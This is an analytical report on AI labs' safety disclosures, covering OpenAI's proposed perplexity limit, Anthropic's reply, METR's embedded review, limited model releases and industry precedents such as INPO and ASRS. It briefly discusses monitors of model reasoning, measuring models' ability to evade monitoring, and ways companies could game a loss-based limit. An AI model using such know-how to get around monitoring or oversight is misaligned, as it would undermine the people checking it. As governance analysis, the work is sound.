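OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's curve on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them into the typical probability each model gave to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

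| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot name | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

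The acceleration may be partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between models from before and after the change.

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would stay below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a milestone defined in advance. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. After reaching it, developers would set the next limit. This is close to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep their capabilities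 at a safety threshold that rises over time.

He acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The curve is capability information and was public from the start. No rival had promised to reciprocate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, news like this can make a close race more dangerous, because a competitor that learns OpenAI has sped up may take fewer safety precautions to keep pace.

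OpenAI limited what it gave away. Rivals cannot test their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they cannot compare their results with OpenAI's, and the figures do not show how OpenAI lowered its loss. OpenAI could also benefit if the industry adopted a measure that its scientist had proposed. The public probably gained most, because outsiders could see for the first time that pretraining had started to improve quickly again after changing little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

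### Anthropic's reply

Twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and described this as "responding in kind". Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, so outside pressure may also have contributed, but the exchange took place without a contract or law requiring it.

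*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own code. Each company learns how fast its rival is improving but not which of them is ahead. This meant that both gave away less in the exchange, but also that they could not yet apply a common limit.

Companies also split text into tokens differently, which adds to the problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit of 0.75 would then treat two equally good models differently. Dividing the total loss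 by the number of characters instead would fix this, though the companies would still need to use the same text.

Kaplan's main objection to a limit on loss is that it misses what models learn in reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
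|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that companies facing a limit could alter the reported number by changing how they trained the model or formatted the test. Another of Kaplan's objections is that companies would have a reason to shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

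A limit on perplexity could still help, although these are good reasons not to rely on loss alone. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If leading companies' private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. The reduction would probably be smaller, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

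In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think other limits would work better. They give an absurd example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. By this measure the model looks useless, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would need to read the company's training methods and data to catch subtler versions.

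Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang" of unused discoveries. A company that had spent the waiting period improving its methods could advance very quickly once the limit rose, or if it broke the limit. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the companies, but note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance. So far, each company has only reported its own past results, which cannot assure a rival that the company is holding back now.

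### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An assessor inside a company can see much more than a published curve shows. METR, the evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedding in AI companies, had such access to Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The access began a month before Amodei called on other companies to admit embedded evaluators.

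METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The estimates compare the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
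| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and is very unsure of that figure too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent research from accelerating further.

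Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of its reasoning. The evaluators state that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, telling them it was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they could not see it.

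The terms did give METR some protection. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they could not if Anthropic were also able to hide its redactions. They still have to trust METR that the missing evidence would help rivals and was not merely embarrassing to Anthropic.

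Confidential access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

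The difference matters because Anthropic's policy defines automated research, for now, by a doubling of the pace of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is conduct information because it concerns how a company applied and reported on its own rules, and a rival could not have learned it from Anthropic's public report.

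Most of the burden of the assessment fell on Anthropic, which gave up staff time and risked an unwelcome verdict. In return, its claims about risk became easier to believe. Competitors gave up nothing and learned that Anthropic was speeding up, but not how. In Gan's model, immediate publication slows the race when every lab does it, but Anthropic alone could not get every lab to do so.

The loss curves are weak evidence that Anthropic's secrecy depends partly on what others reveal. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected without inside information that the complete METR report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the scores in early November, when only its competitors stood to gain from them, and released a version of them a month later, after OpenAI had published its own.

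### Tests and warnings between competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic had already made a more balanced exchange in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models for safety problems. Both published their results on 27 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they tested publicly available models and looked for invented facts and misalignment (behaviour that a model's makers do not want).

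OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

The exchange mostly concerned hazards, and neither company gave up much by taking part. Any customer could have tested the same models, and GPT-4o had been on sale for more than a year. Both companies risked some embarrassment. Users gained a second opinion from testers who had a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and both companies could learn what their own tests had missed. Neither learned anything about what the other was building next. By testing unreleased models, they would have learned more about future dangers, but also more about which company was ahead.

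Researchers from the two companies also publish together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group. It sets out a mathematical way to describe why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, a kind of method that can help every developer without revealing any company's position. Apollo Research has also announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI, which could lead to the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

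The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives its members a standing channel for more sensitive warnings. It announced in March 2025 that they had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The arrangement is reciprocal and confidential, so it should be easier to use than a public announcement.

The weakness of the Forum's agreement is that warnings would go to the sender's closest competitors, whereas the confidential warnings in Ding's model do not go to the rival. Members can safely share a trick that defeats everyone's safeguards, since it reveals little about who is ahead. A company has more reason to hesitate before reporting that its newest unreleased model has gained a dangerous ability. Confidentiality also makes the agreement hard for outsiders to judge, because they would see neither the warnings nor the decisions to withhold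 them.

The Forum's public work carries less risk. Its report on capability assessments describes members' common practices for testing models for dangerous abilities, but does not link any method to a particular company. The report could help a newcomer design better tests, but it would not help a member check whether a particular competitor had run them.

### Limited releases and joint warnings

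In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

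The chosen organizations gained most, because they could search their systems for flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. Anthropic gave up wider sales for about two months. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Much of the remaining burden fell on software maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. Hazard information reduces danger only as fast as somebody can act on it, but Ding's model assumes that defenders always respond.

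When Anthropic explained why it was holding back Mythos Preview, it also told every competitor that it had made a large advance. OpenAI used a similar arrangement later in the year. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so showing both caution and a powerful product also had commercial value. A limited release is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if it had only disadvantages for the company.

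Companies can avoid revealing which of them is ahead by issuing a warning together. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. With so many signatories, readers could not tell which company had the most dangerous model, so in Ding's terms the letter gave a rival no new reason to think that any one laboratory was ahead. The letter was also too general for a hospital to learn which flaw to repair.

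### The cryptography findings

The same companies became more secretive when the danger affected systems that people rely on. In July 2026, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected a system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works only on versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scramble data in fewer rounds than the standard requires. Publishing the attacks therefore helped cryptographers while giving criminals little they could use.

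By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses that they disclosed to the US government before telling the public. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

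The companies answered on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The public statement contains all three kinds of information. It confirms a hazard without identifying it, shows that AI can now find such weaknesses, and describes the companies' conduct in terms that outsiders cannot check. Because the companies issued it jointly, neither had to admit that the other was ahead or take the blame alone for raising the alarm. The confidential disclosure went to a government, which fits the expectation that companies share their most sensitive findings where they can control who sees them.

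The US government gained time to prepare and, potentially, an advantage over others, since the National Security Agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. People in the US and elsewhere who depend on the affected systems bear the risk that someone else will find the same weaknesses first. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy can protect the affected systems only for a while, and their operators will need to know which ones to replace.

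## Other industries that share safety information

AI companies had little experience sharing sensitive safety information before 2025, but other industries have done it for decades. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, chemical companies follow a common safety code, and banks warn each other about hackers. The members of each arrangement had a different reason to disclose, which helps explain why some arrangements worked better than others.

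The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles behind the arrangements that lasted. Two of them bear most directly on disclosure:

- **Monitoring:** the people who check whether members keep the rules are members themselves or answer to the members.
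- **Graduated sanctions:** a first or minor breach brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious breaches bring larger ones.

The other six are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for members in changing the rules, cheap ways to settle disputes, government recognition of the members' right to organize, and several layers of organization for large systems. Monitoring can take very little effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a channel, the next farmer is waiting and will notice if the one before takes too long. As in an assurance game, people are more willing to follow the rules when they can see that others do.

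Companies in the same industry may share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites an earlier finding that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. A shared reputation gives companies a stronger reason to watch each other than to behave well themselves. Suppose an accident at any one of 26 companies would cost each of them $100 million. A careless company that considers only its own loss ignores the $2.5 billion that the other 25 would lose, but those 25 have good reason to inspect it.

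### Nuclear power: "hostages of each other"

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In October, a presidential commission concluded that the nuclear industry had to set and police its own standards as well as obey stricter government ones. In December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO's founding chairman explained that an event at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this idea and draws on more than a hundred interviews. According to Rees, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, all of them feared that the public and the government would not tolerate another. They also had a financial reason to care about each other's safety, because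 the Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor operators contribute to the damages from a serious accident at any one plant. The commentator Devanney argues that the operators founded INPO because they realized they were, in effect, one another's insurers.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in 2011 how INPO inspected nuclear plants. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report.

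INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

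Different audiences therefore received different information:

- All operators could read the lessons from an inspection, with the name of the site removed.
- Chief executives learned one another's grades.
- The industry's mutual insurer could look at the grades but not keep copies. It charged better plants less, and its board would have quickly considered ending the cover of a utility that left INPO.
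- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, met INPO four times a year and heard about serious problems at particular plants.
- The public did not see the grades.

INPO could put strong pressure on a company that failed to act on its warnings, as it did at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. When the company did not act, INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. Its concerns led the NRC to order the plant to shut. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the company's restart plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO rarely needed to involve the regulator. By 2000, it had chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice, according to the management researchers King and Lenox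 in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

It is hard to tell how much INPO improved safety. American plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and the oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit. But every nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own rules after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements of the time, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

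Serious near misses also continued. Lyman (2009) describes how the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a shutdown needed to check the top of the reactor vessel for leaks. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the vessel's steel lid. Lyman criticizes the regulator, but INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

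### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an instruction in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots had told their company, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

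The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, funded largely by the FAA.

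FAA rules prohibit the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar. In that case, it may formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
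- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

NASA protects the people who send the reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the sender for details. NASA then returns the strip with the sender's name on it, which proves that the report arrived on time, and destroys the original report. Reports selected for detailed analysis go into a public database without identifying details.

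The scheme has grown from about 400 reports a month to 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. That is about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but people often act anyway. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint and enlarge a confusing marking on its pavement.

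These numbers measure people's willingness to report, not how dangerous flying is or how many crashes the system has prevented. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against treating the reports as a statistical sample. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when far fewer aircraft flew during the pandemic.

ASRS has no inspectors and no penalty for staying silent, so it satisfies neither of Ostrom's two principles. It can do without them because it promises immunity to people who report, which is valuable only because the FAA punishes pilots. A similar scheme for AI would offer engineers or companies little unless they already faced penalties for the mistakes they reported.

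### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

In December 1984, gas escaping from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded by adopting Responsible Care, a programme begun in Canada, and making it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices.

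The programme required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but had not expelled any when King and Lenox studied it in 2000.

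King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used US government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry.

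Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry, by about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. The yearly rate of reduction in total emissions also rose less among members after the programme began, by about 2 percentage points compared with about 11 among non-members.

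The evidence that membership itself slowed improvement is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at first, which would have made them look dirtier. The results still give good reason to doubt that the programme made members improve faster.

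Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. Using records from 3,278 plants up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. Members may have joined partly for protection. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look like careful ones.

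The programme does seem to have helped in other ways. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that the programme cut accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69 per cent, although a different method gave a reduction of only 0.66. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care had begun. Members may have worked hardest on preventing accidents because accidents make news and damage the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine emissions attract less attention.

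The usual lesson from these studies is that the programme needed outside checks. The industry had begun to add them by 2002, when its spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. But in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

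An auditor may be able to confirm that a company has a management system without showing that the system reduces pollution. Illinois's audits of AI safety frameworks could have the same weakness.

### Cybersecurity: warnings with legal protection

In 1998, a presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Financial companies opened one in 1999, and others followed in industries such as electricity and health care. A bank that detects an attack can send its centre the attacker's internet addresses, a sample of the malicious software or a description of the flaw the attacker used. The centre passes the warning to other members, who can block the same attack. A colour code shows how widely each recipient may share it.

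Members have a direct reason to take part because criminals often use the same methods against many companies. A rival bank also learns almost nothing about the sender's products or plans from a warning about an attacker's address. But a company can receive warnings without sending any, and its centre may never know what it has kept back. Successful attacks are also more embarrassing to report than failed ones, although other members may learn more from the successful ones.

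Companies also worried that sharing could expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed this in several ways:

- Companies do not break federal antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats, or helping each other respond to them, for cybersecurity purposes.
- Nobody can sue a company for sharing threat information in the way the act requires, which includes removing personal details that are unrelated to the threat.
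- Public records laws do not require the government to release what companies have shared.
- Regulators generally cannot use the information to take action against the company that supplied it.

The act's antitrust protection does not cover competitors who fix prices, divide up a market or exchange information about "future competitive planning". AI companies could probably use it to share details of an attack on their systems, but it would not be a defense to the main allegation in the antitrust suit over "Pacing the Frontier".

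Congress also made the act temporary. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A later extension ran to 30 September 2026, and protection after that date depends on another renewal. Companies are less likely to set up lasting arrangements when the legal protection they rely on may lapse every few months.

It is unclear how much the act increased sharing. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that use of the government's automated sharing system had fallen sharply since 2020. Even when the law protects companies that share information, they still need a reason to do it.

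### Monitoring and sanctions compared

| | Main reason to disclose | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | One accident could hurt every operator | Inspectors, many of them from other utilities | Explaining to peers, higher insurance costs, referral to the regulator, shutdown |
| ASRS | A report can protect a pilot from punishment | Nobody | None for silence, though the FAA can punish the original violation |
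| Responsible Care before 2002 | Public distrust, and a condition of trade association membership | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| Cybersecurity centres | Useful warnings from others | Mostly nobody | A centre can exclude members who misuse information |

INPO fits Ostrom's principles best. Its members helped with the monitoring, and its penalties began with brief embarrassment in front of other executives. Responsible Care had only peer pressure and expulsion. Expulsion was too severe for a small breach, and the association would have lost the member's fees.

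ASRS and the cybersecurity centres suggest that an industry can share information about hazards without monitoring or sanctions if people benefit from providing it. Information about companies' own conduct is harder to obtain voluntarily, because the companies with the most to hide gain the least from reporting honestly. An AI industry body could therefore start by sharing warnings, but its members would need inspections before they could rely on one another to show restraint. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is closer to a cybersecurity centre than to INPO.

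The comparison rests on only four cases, which differ in much more than their rules. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, that regulation limited competition between utilities, and that the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed it. Any of these could explain INPO's success just as well as its inspections do. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's view that effective programmes combine outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

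### Where AI differs

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, which should make monitoring easier. Their chief executives would form a smaller group than INPO's, and each would notice if another stopped attending meetings. But anonymity offers less protection in a small industry. Removing a pilot's name from a report works because thousands of other pilots could have made the same mistake. If only two companies have models capable of a new kind of attack, their rivals would have at least an even chance of guessing which one sent an anonymous warning about it. An AI scheme might have to delay such reports or combine several into one, and either would make them less useful to defenders.

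A small group of American companies would also leave out their foreign rivals. The nuclear industry is a somewhat encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges for them to review one another's plants. But those operators were not racing to build a reactor that would give one side a decisive advantage.

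AI companies also have more to lose from an inspection, because their most valuable secrets are the methods they use to build their product. An inspector from a rival AI company might learn how to build a better model, whereas a visitor from another nuclear utility can learn how a utility trains its operators without being able to take its customers. A similar concern came up in the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill, when Michael Bromwich, then the US regulator of offshore drilling, told the oil spill commission that companies might resist INPO-style inspections if these revealed confidential technology.

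This need not rule out inspections. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the same commission that "safety is not proprietary" and said his company shared its best practices with others. An inspector can check whether an AI company ran its safety tests on time, or whether managers overruled the safety team, without publishing how the company trains its models. In AI, however, safety and capability are often hard to separate, as METR found when Anthropic removed much of its evidence. The inspectors need not come from rivals. INPO paid its permanent staff salaries comparable to the industry's, which helped it recruit experts. An AI body could do the same, though it would lose some of what companies learn when their employees inspect other companies.

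AI also has not had an accident that everyone in the industry regards as a shared threat. The nuclear, aviation and chemical schemes all followed well-known disasters. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and although it helped bring evaluators into AI companies, it did not lead the companies to grade one another.

A frightening accident would give AI companies a stake in each other's safety only if customers, voters or governments blamed the whole industry. If they blamed only the company responsible, its rivals might gain customers. Disasters also do not always lead to a good response. Bhopal led to a programme without inspections or effective penalties. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the oil industry promised large sums for research into cleaning up spills, but the oil spill commission found that it soon forgot these commitments. Waiting for a disaster can also lead to avoidable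 deaths, since a shared report of the United crew's near miss in 1974 might have saved the 92 people on Flight 514.

An AI industry body would also lack some of the outside support that INPO had. No federal agency can yet close an American AI developer for poor safety the way the NRC can close a reactor. Industry bodies cannot easily impose heavy penalties themselves, because antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another. INPO could leave the heaviest penalties to the insurer and the regulator. Insurers might someday play a similar role in AI, but only once they can judge how likely a serious accident is.

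Without a strong regulator, self-policing can do harm by making government action seem unnecessary. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission also warned against letting an industry's lobbyists set its safety standards. Companies had told it that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, increasingly wrote standards that almost any operator could already meet. The commission therefore wanted a separate safety body with its own inspectors. By the same reasoning, AI companies would need to keep any body that grades them separate from their lobbying groups.

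## Arms control and the conditions for accepting inspection

Rival states have more to fear from inspection than companies do, because a government that learns its enemy's weaknesses can exploit them in a war. Even so, some states have let a rival's officers inspect their missile bases. Arms control agreements provide the longest record of when rivals accept that risk and when they refuse it.

Arms control agreements are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016 when joint limits could have saved some of the money. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could dispel the fear by giving inspectors enough access. In their view, states don't give that access because it could also expose their weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

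### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm in secret, and state A may respond with an arms race or a war that costs both sides. Under a deal, A gives B better terms in whatever they are disputing, and B stays unarmed. B has no reason to cheat secretly if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- **λ** is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, and **k** is what the programme costs B.
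- **τ** is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.
- **G** is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after A had caught and punished it.
- **S** is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict.
- **δ** is again the weight they put on the next period.

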